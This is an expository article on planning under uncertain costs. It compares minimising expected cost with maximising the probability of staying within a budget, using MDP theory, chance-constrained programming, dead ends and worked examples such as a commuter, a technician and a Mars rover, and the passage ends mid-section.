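# Planning under a cost limit: maximising the probability of staying within budget versus minimising expected cost

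## Uncertain costs, budgets and the objectives compared

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions when the planner knows only the probabilities of their results. A delivery may take forty minutes or seventy, depending on the traffic. If the cost of each action is uncertain, the total is uncertain too, and "the cheapest plan" can mean more than one thing. It usually means the plan with the lowest average cost, but someone with a fixed budget or a deadline may instead want the plan most likely to stay within that limit.

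Both objectives arise in route planning. Liu, Blandin and Samaranayake (2018) report in *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks* that most routing applications offer the route with the least expected travel time. A traveller with a flight to catch, however, cares more about a high probability of being on time. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2014) gives delivery trucks with strict deadlines, environmental crises, business decisions and space missions as other cases where a good average may not be enough. Researchers have also proposed compromises. A planner can minimise average cost while requiring that overspending stay rare, or can account for the size of the overspending, for instance through the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

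### Plans, policies and the total cost

A plan is a sequence of actions fixed before execution starts, such as a list of roads from a depot to a customer. A policy is a rule for choosing each action during execution, based on the current state and sometimes the cost already incurred. A driver following a policy may leave the motorway if the first twenty minutes have been slow, whereas a driver following a plan keeps to the listed roads.

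The standard model for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP). Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham define an MDP by a set of states, a start state, a set of actions, transition probabilities, costs and a set of goal states. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The cost of that step, c(s, a, s′), is zero or more. Once execution enters a goal state, it stays there at no further cost. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

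Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the total cost C is the sum of the step costs along it. C is random because the same policy can produce different totals on different runs. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities (Hou, 2017, *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion*). Adding the probabilities of all trajectories with the same total gives the probability of that total, and these probabilities form the policy's cost distribution. A fixed plan also has a cost distribution. If the plan is a list of roads to take, this is the distribution of their total travel time.

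Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, assign an infinite total cost to executions that never reach the goal. Every action in their model costs at least 1, so an endless execution would have infinite cost anyway. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham allow zero-cost actions, so an agent could loop forever at no cost; assigning an infinite total cost prevents such a loop from counting as within budget. Under this convention, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of never reaching the goal has an infinite expected cost, even though it may be very likely to reach the goal within budget. Hou calls a policy "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1, and calls a state a "dead end" if no policy can reach the goal from it.

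### The two objectives

The expected cost, E[C], is the average of the possible total costs, each weighted by its probability. The conventional objective is to find the plan or policy that minimises E[C].

The alternative to minimising expected cost requires a budget B, which the total cost C should not exceed. When cost is measured in time, the budget is a deadline. The objective is to find the plan or policy that maximises the budget probability, P(C ≤ B), which is the probability that execution reaches the goal at a total cost of at most B. An execution that costs more than B or never reaches the goal is an overrun.

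*Efficient Stochastic Routing in Path-Centric Uncertain Road Networks* (2024) gives a typical statement of the problem for fixed plans. A driver leaves at 8:00 a.m. with a budget of 60 minutes and must find the path most likely to reach the destination in that time. A policy lets the driver reroute along the way, so the search is over rules instead of paths. The best policy's probability of staying within budget is never lower than the best fixed plan's, because a driver who can reroute can also choose to follow a fixed path.

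Both objectives are averages over the same cost distribution. Minimising expected cost uses the average of the cost C itself. Maximising the probability of staying within the budget B uses the average of a score that is 1 if an execution stays within the budget and 0 if it does not, which is exactly P(C ≤ B). Hou describes this objective as the expected value of a utility function with a single step. The score is the same however much of the budget is left over, and the same for a small overrun as for a ruinous one.

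Randour and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter who can cycle, drive or take the train. Cycling takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train gets him to work in 37 minutes with probability 0.9. If it is late, it comes within the next 3 minutes with probability 0.9, so if he waits for it he arrives within 40 minutes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Driving has the lowest expected time, but if his boss expects him within 40 minutes at least 95 per cent of the time, he can meet that requirement by taking the train and waiting if it is late.

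An optimal policy for expected cost needs only the current state, because past spending is the same for every remaining option. An optimal policy for the budget probability generally also needs the remaining budget, which is B minus the cost spent so far. Hou and colleagues therefore define such a policy on augmented states, each of which pairs a state of the MDP with a remaining budget. A low remaining budget can favour safer or riskier actions, depending on the problem. Hou and colleagues' intuition, that an agent can take riskier actions while it has spent little and should avoid them near the limit, is therefore right in some problems and backwards in others. Suppose one leg of a journey is left, with a choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 2 or 8 with equal probability, 5 on average. A planner who minimises expected cost chooses the sure cost regardless of past spending.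 A planner who maximises the budget probability also chooses it with 5 left in the budget. With 3 left, that planner chooses the gamble, because the sure cost would exceed the budget and the gamble stays within it half the time.

### The reverse question

A planner can fix the probability and look for the smallest budget that achieves it, instead of fixing the budget and maximising the probability. For a given plan and a required probability p, this budget is the smallest b for which P(C ≤ b) ≥ p. It is called the p-quantile of the cost, or a percentile when p is expressed in per cent. The planner then picks the plan or policy with the lowest quantile. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, use this criterion as the objective and give an algorithm for it.

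Randour and colleagues pose a yes-or-no problem: does some policy reach the goal at a total cost of at most ℓ with probability at least α? For a fixed ℓ, the largest α for which the answer is yes is the highest achievable probability of staying within budget, and for a fixed α, the smallest such ℓ is the smallest sufficient budget.

### Two plans with normal costs

The budget probability has a simple formula when the total cost follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This is often a fair approximation when the total is a sum of many independent costs of similar size. Write μ for the mean of C and σ for its standard deviation. Then (C − μ)/σ follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and

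P(C ≤ B) = Φ((B − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The quantity inside the brackets is the slack between the budget and the average cost, measured in standard deviations. Because Φ always increases, the plan with the most slack on that measure has the highest budget probability.

Two plans each have a budget of 11. Plan A has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Plan B has a mean cost of 9 and a standard deviation of 4.

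| | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Slack in standard deviations | Budget probability at 11 | Budget needed for probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.977 | 10.8 |
| Plan B | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 15.6 |

Plan B costs 1 less than plan A on average, so its expected cost is 2 below the budget, while plan A's is 1 below. But plan B's cost varies so much that its margin of 2 is only half a standard deviation. Plan B exceeds the budget in about 31 runs out of 100, and plan A in about 2. A planner who minimises expected cost therefore chooses plan B, while one who maximises the probability of staying within budget chooses plan A.

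The last column gives the smallest budget that covers the cost with a given probability p. Solving the formula for the budget gives μ + σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645, a 95 per cent chance of staying within budget requires a budget 0.8 above average cost for plan A and 6.6 above it for plan B.

The normal curve is an idealisation, since it gives plan B about a 1 per cent chance of costing less than zero, which is impossible for a journey or repair. The error is small for a comparison at a budget of 11.

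### A requirement or an objective

People often discuss the budget probability under the heading of chance constraints, and the term causes some confusion. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, such as P(C ≤ 11) ≥ 0.95. Plan A meets this constraint and plan B does not, but the constraint does not rank the plans that meet it. If the required probability were 0.65, both plans would meet it, and a planner minimising expected cost subject to the constraint would choose plan B. Maximising P(C ≤ 11) leads to plan A without any required probability.

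The requirement came first, in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959), which presented it as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) trace it to work for Standard Oil of New Jersey on making, storing and distributing heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. They had first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but this method prepares for the worst move of a clairvoyant and hostile opponent, which seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but its records showed that it had failed on several occasions. It needed a rule that would hold almost always, and a chance constraint expresses such a rule.

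In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) also treated the probability as an objective. They distinguished an "E model" that maximises an expected value, a "V model" that minimises a variance, and a "P model" that maximises a probability. They connected the P model with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best possible.

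*Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Kirby, 1965) presents the E and P models side by side. Let R be the uncertain return from a set of decisions and k a return the firm considers satisfactory. The E model maximises E[R], and the P model maximises P(R ≥ k). Counting costs as negative returns and setting k = −B turns P(R ≥ k) into P(C ≤ B), so the P model is the budget objective in another notation. Both models also contain chance constraints, for example on resources. A P model can therefore maximise one probability while requiring others to stay above set levels, which may be one reason why probability objectives and chance constraints are confused.

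Charnes and Kirby also noticed that a P model tends to have many optimal solutions, because raising the return further above k does not improve the objective. Similarly, with a budget of 11, a plan that always costs 6 ties with one that always costs 10. A planner who prefers to spend less has to add a tie-breaking rule.

### Later versions and other names

Transport researchers usually credit the routing version to Frank (1969), in *Shortest Paths in Probabilistic Graphs*. Both Liu and colleagues and *Providing Reliable Route Guidance*, a Northwestern University report, credit him with defining the optimal path as the one most likely to take no more than a given time. The abstract of Frank's paper is mainly about the probability distribution of the shortest path's length when branch lengths are random, and it mentions comparing paths only briefly at the end. Frank's route was a fixed plan.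 Liu and colleagues credit Fan and co-authors (2005) with the extension to policies, in which the traveller chooses each next road based on the time already used. This version is usually called stochastic on-time arrival.

The idea went by other names in MDP theory. White's *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993) deals with policies that maximise the probability that total reward exceeds a given level. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less, so the setting differs slightly from one where costs add up at full value until a goal is reached. White derived an optimality equation, proved that an optimal stationary policy (one that does not change with time) exists, and described algorithms for finding one. *Optimal threshold probability in undiscounted Markov decision processes with a target set* (2004) removes the discounting and uses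 the total accumulated before the process first reaches a target, which is closer to a journey with a budget.

Hou and colleagues credit the goal-based version with a cost limit to a 1998 paper by Yu, Lin and Yan on the "first arrival target distribution function". Hou and colleagues call the model a risk-sensitive MDP, and Hou's dissertation uses the term "risk-sensitive criterion". Xu and Mannor (2011) call maximising the probability of reaching a performance target "probabilistic goal Markov decision processes", which is also their paper's title. Randour and colleagues call their yes-or-no version the stochastic shortest path percentile problem.

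"Risk-sensitive" is the name most likely to mislead. Many authors use it for other criteria, such as the expected value of an exponential function of cost. It also suggests caution, but the budget objective does not always produce cautious plans. In the earlier example, the planner had to gamble when it had 3 left to spend on the last leg.

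## The case for minimising expected cost

One argument for minimising expected cost is that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y], whether or not X and Y are independent. Suppose a route has two roads, and each takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability. Each road takes 30 minutes on average, so the route averages 60, however the delays on the two roads are related. But the probability of finishing within 70 minutes is 0.75 if the delays are independent, 0.5 if they always coincide and 1 if exactly one road is delayed each time.

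A planner who minimises expected cost therefore needs only one number for each action, its mean cost. The average time on each road is much easier to estimate than the joint distribution of delays across a whole city. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, make this simplification at the outset. Where the cost of an action depends on the state it leads to, they replace it with the average

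c̄(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) c(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Policies need one qualification. A slow first road may be a sign that the second will be slow too, and a driver who can reroute should use that information. The state must then include what the driver has learned about the traffic, and c̄(s, a) is the mean cost given that state.

### The Bellman equation

The stochastic shortest path problem is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit Eaton and Zadeh with first formulating it, for intercepting a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

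Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. At the goal, V is zero. At every other state it satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = minₐ [ c̄(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

The bracket contains the mean cost of taking action a now plus the expected cost of continuing optimally from the resulting state. The best action minimises this sum. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) sets out the standard problem with the same equation, so the equation remains the starting point even for work on risk.

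A technician has a broken machine. An attempted repair costs 2 and works half the time, and a replacement costs 5 and always works. The minimum expected cost from the broken state, V, satisfies V = min(2 + ½V, 5). If she keeps trying repairs, V = 2 + ½V, so V = 4, which is less than the cost of replacement. Value iteration can also find this number by putting a guess for V into the right-hand side of the first equation and repeating with the result. Starting from 0, it gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4.

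If three repairs have failed, she has spent 6, more than a replacement would have cost. She should still try a fourth, because her expected total is 6 + 4 if she goes on repairing and 6 + 5 if she replaces the machine. The 6 is in both totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Money already spent doesn't affect the choice in any problem of this kind, so a plan needs only one action for each state.

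Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. They assume that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it is sure to reach the goal from every state, and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. The first assumption fails if there are dead ends, because no policy can reach the goal from them.

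### The linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. Randour and colleagues write the stochastic shortest path problem in this form, with one variable V(s) for each state other than the goal:

maximise Σ V(s)

subject to V(s) ≤ c̄(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every such state s and every action a available in it.

Maximising the values V(s) gives the minimum expected cost because the constraints keep each V(s) from exceeding the cost of any available action, and the largest values that satisfy them all solve the Bellman equation. For the technician, the constraints are V ≤ 2 + ½V and V ≤ 5. The first simplifies to V ≤ 4, so the maximum is 4.

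The linear program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Choosing the action whose constraint has the smallest right-hand side in each state then gives an optimal policy.

*The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) uses a second version of the linear program, whose variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action. The constraints balance expected arrivals and departures at each state, and the objective is to minimise the sum of each action's expected count times its mean cost. The technician who always repairs makes 2 attempts on average at a cost of 2 each, which again gives 4. Guillot and Stauffer show that the corner points of the feasible region correspond to policies with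 one fixed action per state. If the program has an optimum, it has one at a corner, so neither randomising nor remembering the past can reduce the minimum expected cost.

The polynomial guarantee is limited because the running time depends on the number of digits in the costs and probabilities, as well as on the number of states and actions. Guillot and Stauffer described removing the dependence on digits as a major open problem. The number of states is also a limit. Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues point out in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (2018) that it often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states.

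Planners therefore use heuristic search to avoid exploring most states. In *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) note that each action corresponds to a constraint in the linear program, and that most constraints do not affect the optimum. Their algorithm, CG-iLAO\*, adds an action to the search only when the current solution violates its constraint. It skipped up to 57 per cent of the actions that its predecessor, iLAO\*, considered, and solved problems up to three times as fast.

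### Repeated runs and pooled budgets

Minimising expected cost needs a better justification than ease of computation, and the main one applies to plans that are run many times. By the law of large numbers, the average cost of many independent runs approaches the expected cost, so the plan with the lower expected cost will almost surely have the lower total cost after enough runs.

Plan A has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while plan B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. In a single run of each, plan B costs less about 60 per cent of the time. Over 100 independent runs of each, plan B has the lower total with probability 0.993. The mean of the total is 100 times that of one run, but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large because high and low costs partly cancel out.

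| 100 independent runs | Mean total | Standard deviation | Probability of at most 1,100 | Probability of at most 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1,000 | 5 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Plan B | 900 | 40 | almost 1 | 0.933 |

For a single run with a budget of 11, plan A was much safer than plan B. If 100 runs share a budget of 1,100, both plans almost surely stay within it. Plan A is still more likely to do so, but by only about three in ten million, so maximising that probability means spending an extra 100 on average to remove a negligible risk. If the shared budget is 960, plan A almost surely exceeds it, while plan B usually stays within it.

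This argument depends on the runs sharing one budget. A maintenance department that pays for a year's repairs from one account has a pooled budget, so a cheap repair in March helps pay for an expensive one in June. Deadlines are usually separate, because arriving twenty minutes early on Monday doesn't help someone who misses a flight on Tuesday. If each of the 100 runs has its own budget of 11, plan A overruns about 2 times and plan B about 31. Repetition then favours plan A, because the failures add up over the runs.

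The runs must also be close to independent. The expected total cost is the sum of the runs' expected costs even when the runs are dependent, but high and low costs cancel less when they are positively correlated. If the costs of any two runs of plan B have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because bad weather affects many of them, the standard deviation of the total rises from 40 to about 132. The probability of staying within 1,100 then falls from near certainty to about 0.935, assuming the total is still normally distributed.

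Officials often ask cost estimators to budget large programmes at a higher confidence level, so that an overrun is less likely. In a presentation, the company MCR (2011) argues that funding decisions should rest on a project's risk-adjusted mean cost instead. That advice suits a funder who can move money between many unrelated projects much better than it suits the manager of a single project with a fixed allocation.

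Philosophers extend the argument from the 100 runs to a whole lifetime of decisions. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares two ways to donate $50. One cures one person of blindness for certain, and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. A donor with a particular risk-averse utility function prefers the sure cure if the choice arises once, but prefers the gamble if it arises 10,000 times with independent results. If every decision belongs to a long sequence like this, risk aversion would seem to make almost no practical difference.

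Wilkinson rejects that conclusion. The argument requires the agent to choose the best overall sequence and keep to it, which is a disputed principle. Even if the agent does so, risk-averse theories can differ from expected value when the options have equal means, when the stakes are especially high, or when few decisions remain. The last two exceptions matter most for budgets, since a planner may have one run left and a lot to lose in it.

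### When every unit of cost does equal harm

Minimising expected cost also requires no cut-off, which is an advantage even when a plan is carried out only once. Many budgets are round numbers or the result of negotiation, and going slightly over them does little damage. With a budget of 11, a planner who maximises the probability of staying within budget counts a cost of 10.99 as a success and 11.01 as a failure, while one who minimises expected cost treats them as differing by 0.02.

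If each extra unit of cost does equal harm, expected harm is proportional to expected cost, so minimising one minimises the other, even for a single run. This assumption is often reasonable for small sums of money or a few minutes on an ordinary journey. It fails when the amounts are large relative to what the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has a 50 per cent chance of paying 20,000, an average gain of 1,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought it reasonable for a rich man to buy the ticket but not for a pauper, since money matters more to someone who has little.

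### A single run with a hard limit

The case for minimising expected cost is weakest when a task happens only once and has a real cost limit. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives a Mars rover's route and a retirement savings plan as examples, and notes that the law of large numbers does not apply to them. Minimising expected cost means accepting any amount of risk for a slightly lower average cost.

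Suppose a rover has 11 units of energy and is lost if it runs out. Plan B uses one unit less than plan A on average, but loses the rover with probability 0.31 instead of 0.02. If leftover energy has no further use, the saving has no value. Averaging over the space agency's many decisions does not justify plan B either, because energy saved on other missions cannot bring back a lost rover. The harm comes almost entirely from exceeding the limit, which expected cost does not take into account.

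### Adding a penalty for lateness

A defender of expected cost can reply that this example leaves out part of the cost. If losing the rover is so bad, the planner should put a price on it and minimise the expected total including that price. With a fixed penalty K for an overrun, the objective becomes

E[C] + K × (1 − P(C ≤ B)).

This reply describes well what the planner wants. With a budget of 11, any penalty above about 3.5 makes plan A better, and the penalty for losing a rover would be far higher. But the objective now includes the probability of staying within budget, so the mean cost of each action is no longer enough to evaluate even a fixed plan.

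The penalty also makes the best policy depend on past spending again. Suppose the technician must pay a penalty of 10 if her total cost exceeds her budget. The table gives the expected future cost, including any penalty, of each choice she can make while the machine is still broken, assuming she chooses optimally afterwards.

| Remaining budget | Try a repair | Replace the machine | Better choice |
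|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.5 | 5 | Repair |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5 | Replace |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | Repair |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | Repair |

With 7 left, she can afford one failed repair and then a replacement. With 5 left, she can afford a replacement only if she buys it now, and with 3 left, a repair is her only chance of avoiding the penalty. The machine is in the same state in all three cases, so a policy with one action per state cannot be optimal for all of them, and she has to track what she has spent.

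A different penalty will rarely avoid the problem. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied problems with a finite number of steps and no discounting. They proved that a planner can optimise an objective exactly by working backwards through the states alone only if the objective has a "translation property". This means that adding the same amount to the outcomes of two options never reverses the preference between them. A fixed penalty lacks this property, as the technician's choices show. Among objectives that change continuously with the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and a family based on exponential functions qualify. A charge for each minute of lateness is continuous but is neither of these, so it too requires a record of past cost.

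Under an exponential penalty, past cost multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, because e^(x+y) = e^x × e^y, and so leaves their order unchanged. A planner can therefore use an exponential penalty to discourage large totals and still ignore past cost. However, the penalty rises smoothly with cost, with no jump at a limit such as a deadline or an empty battery.

A planner can handle most other penalties by including past cost in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this running record the "stock" and show that for many objectives an optimal policy then needs only the current state and the stock. This works for the lateness penalty, but Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as needing much more computation in practice, since the planner must choose an action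 for every combination of state and past cost. Maximising the budget probability has the same requirement, so a planner who adds a lateness penalty loses most of the computational advantage of minimising expected cost.

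## The case for maximising the probability of staying under budget

The case for maximising the probability of staying under budget is strongest when the limit is hard, meaning that a small overrun does about as much harm as a large one. If an electric car runs out of power, the driver is stranded whether the charger is one kilometre away or ten. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham give this example in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* and argue that such drivers care more about not being stranded than about arriving several minutes earlier. Xu and Mannor describe someone driving to the airport for a plane that leaves soon, who cares less about the expected travel time than about catching the plane.

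*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) describes a research project whose investigators can hire a programmer, visit collaborators or buy equipment. Each action costs money and has an uncertain result, and the investigators want to meet the project's goals within its budget. As an everyday reason not to minimise the average, the paper notes that someone who doesn't want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. Suppose the walk takes 25 minutes and the bus journey, including the wait, takes 10 or 35 with equal probability. Someone with 30 minutes available would always be on time by walking but would be late half the time by bus, even though the bus averages 22.5 minutes.

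Many of these tasks also happen only once, so no later runs can make up for a bad result. Hou and colleagues call minimising expected cost inappropriate for high-stakes problems, because a policy with a low average cost may still have a small chance of an exorbitant one. As the remedy, they present Yu, Lin and Yan's objective of maximising the probability of staying within budget. This is a good remedy if the limit is hard, but if it is soft, an exorbitant cost is much worse than a slight overrun, and the objective treats them as equally bad.

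### The commuter's choice

The commuter described by Randour and colleagues has to reach work within 40 minutes. Randour (2016), in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, gives the traffic probabilities. Taking the car adds 1 minute to a drive of 20 minutes with probability 0.2, 30 minutes with probability 0.7 or 70 minutes with probability 0.1. The average is

1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 33 minutes.

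If he drives, he takes 21 minutes in light traffic and 31 minutes in medium traffic, so he meets the deadline with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

The train gets him to work in 37 minutes if it is on time. Each wait adds 3 minutes, and he needs a first wait with probability 0.1, a second with probability 0.01, and so on. If he always waits, the expected number of waits is 1/9 and his average time is 37 + 3/9, or about 37.3 minutes.

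| | Average time (minutes) | Longest possible time (minutes) | Probability of arriving within 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 | 0.9 |
| Train, always waiting | 37.3 | no limit | 0.99 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The train takes about 4.3 minutes longer than the car on average, but it reduces the chance of being late from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If he has the same deadline on 200 mornings a year, he will be late about 20 times by car and twice by train.

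He can do slightly better than always waiting if he goes home and drives when the train is still missing after one wait. By then 5 minutes have passed, and the next possible train would get him to work after 43 minutes at the earliest, which is past the deadline. If going home takes 2 minutes, as long as it took to reach the station, he arrives on time by car unless the traffic is heavy. This raises the probability of meeting the deadline from 0.99 to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999.

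Randour recommends comparing options by their average for long-run decisions, such as whether to buy a car or a yearly train pass. For the morning of a very important meeting, he recommends an option that guarantees arrival on time. If the meeting starts in 60 minutes, the bicycle provides that guarantee, because it always takes 45. If the meeting starts in 40 minutes, no option does, and the bicycle, which has the shortest worst case, is certain to be late. Ranking options by their probability of staying within budget is still sensible when no guarantee is possible.

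### Naming a budget

A planner can also discourage long journeys by minimising the average of an exponential penalty, e^(λC), where a larger λ means a stronger aversion to risk. The commuter then has to choose λ. At λ = 0.03 per minute, taking the car has a lower average penalty than always waiting for the train, but at λ = 0.04 it has a higher one. Few people could say which value describes them better, but most know what time they have to be at work.

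Xu and Mannor cite studies which found that, in everyday decisions, people see risk mainly as failure to reach a goal they have set. This suggests that people find a budget a natural way to express what they want. It doesn't show that they are right to ignore everything else about the outcome, or that the harm begins at the budget they name.

### A utility function with one step

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Maximising the probability of staying within budget fits this theory, because that probability is the average of a step function that assigns a utility of 1 to any total cost of at most B and 0 to any higher cost.

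Maximising the probability of staying within budget maximises expected utility for a step utility function that drops at the budget limit. A critic therefore has to argue that this function is wrong for the problem. Minimising expected cost also maximises expected utility, with utility −C, where C is the cost, so the dispute is about how much harm each level of cost does.

Choosing at random between two policies can't give a higher probability of staying within budget than the better policy does, because the resulting probability is a weighted average of the two. Xu and Mannor use this argument to prove that randomising never helps in problems with a fixed number of steps.

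If the budget itself is uncertain, utility falls gradually as cost rises, rather than in a single step. Suppose the commuter's meeting will start in either 40 or 50 minutes, with equal probability. A 45-minute journey then has a 0.5 probability of being on time. In general, if the budget B is random and independent of the cost, the utility of a cost c is P(B ≥ c). Conversely, a planner can treat any utility that falls from 1 to 0 with rising cost as the probability of staying within some random budget.

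Xu and Mannor cite an axiomatic justification of target probabilities by Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996), who interpret expected utility as the probability of meeting a random target. This interpretation supports the use of budgets in general, but gives no special support to a single known budget. A budget can still represent harm that rises smoothly with cost, but only if the budget is random.

### Dead ends

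Expected cost has a further difficulty when a task can fail permanently. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of climbing Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of a fatal accident, which is a dead end because the climber can no longer reach the goal. Every policy therefore has infinite expected cost, and a route with a 2 per cent chance of death is no better by that measure than one with a 20 per cent chance.

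A planner can use the probability of staying within budget to compare any two policies, even if neither is sure to reach the goal. A run that enters a dead end counts as an overrun and adds only its own probability to the total probability of overrun.

If there is no limit on cost, the objective becomes the maximum goal probability, the highest probability of ever reaching the goal. Hou and colleagues point out that this is the budget objective with an unlimited budget. It is also an upper limit on the probability of reaching the goal within any budget. If climbers can reach the summit with probability at most 0.9, extra supplies cannot raise their budget probability above 0.9. The budget objective can also be treated as a goal-probability objective by including the remaining budget in the state and making any state with the budget overspent a dead end. Maximising the budget probability then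 means maximising the probability of reaching the goal from the starting budget.

A defender of minimising expected cost can respond by assigning dead ends a finite penalty. Kolobov and his co-authors describe someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get her there in time, while a regular airline is much cheaper but she may miss the connection. If she misses the concert, she loses only the price of the ticket, so she should take the regular airline. If she maximised her probability of arriving, she would take the jet however much it cost.

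It is harder to set a penalty for failure when failure is a disaster. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, while the other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie even though the first fails half the time. A higher penalty favours the safe action.

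Kolobov and colleagues prove that, in any problem of this kind, a large enough penalty leads to policies that maximise the goal probability. They knew of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, but 500 was large enough in all their test problems. Solving the problems with this penalty was also at least ten times as fast as maximising the goal probability directly. A planner can therefore still minimise expected cost in problems with dead ends if it can set a reasonable penalty for failure, or simply a very large one.

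### Savings below the budget

One objection to the budget objective is that it ignores how far under budget a policy comes in. Suppose the commuter's deadline is 60 minutes instead of 40. Cycling always meets it. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) describes another policy that always meets it: go to the station, and if the train is delayed three times in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.3 minutes. Both policies have a budget probability of 1, so a planner that considers only that probability may tell the commuter to cycle every day.

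Bruyère and colleagues make the general objection that policies limiting the probability of bad outcomes don't exclude those outcomes or ensure a good average. Their own method looks for a low expected cost among the policies that provide a worst-case guarantee.

The budget objective can be fixed in a similar way. The planner first finds the highest achievable probability of staying within budget, then chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that achieve it. With a deadline of 60 minutes, this method selects the train with the bicycle as a fallback, which saves the commuter almost 8 minutes on average with no added risk of being late.

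Dead ends complicate the tie-break, because they can make the expected cost of all the tied policies infinite. Kolobov and colleagues therefore average the cost over successful runs only. Their method first computes P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that does not achieve it. It then replaces each remaining transition probability T(s, a, s′) with

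T(s, a, s′) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s).

This is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run eventually succeeds. With these probabilities, no run enters a dead end, so the planner can minimise expected cost by the usual methods.

For example, suppose climbers leave a camp and find the route either clear or icy, with equal probability. They always reach the summit when the route is clear, and the climb takes 2 days. They reach it half the time when the route is icy, and a successful climb then takes 5 days. The probability of success from the camp is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The route is clear in two thirds (0.5/0.75) of successful climbs, so the average successful climb takes ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3 days.

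Breaking ties by the average cost of successful runs has a drawback when the failures are overruns instead of deaths. If two policies have the same probability of staying within budget, this tie-break selects the one whose successful runs cost slightly less, even if its overruns are far larger. When every run eventually reaches the goal, the average cost over all runs is a better tie-break because it includes the overruns.

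### After the budget is lost

The other objection is that the budget probability gives no guidance once success is impossible, which can happen well before the money or time has run out. If a commuter with a 40-minute deadline leaves home and finds that heavy traffic will make the trip take 71 minutes, every choice he makes from then on has a budget probability of zero. Driving on to work and turning back are equally good by that measure.

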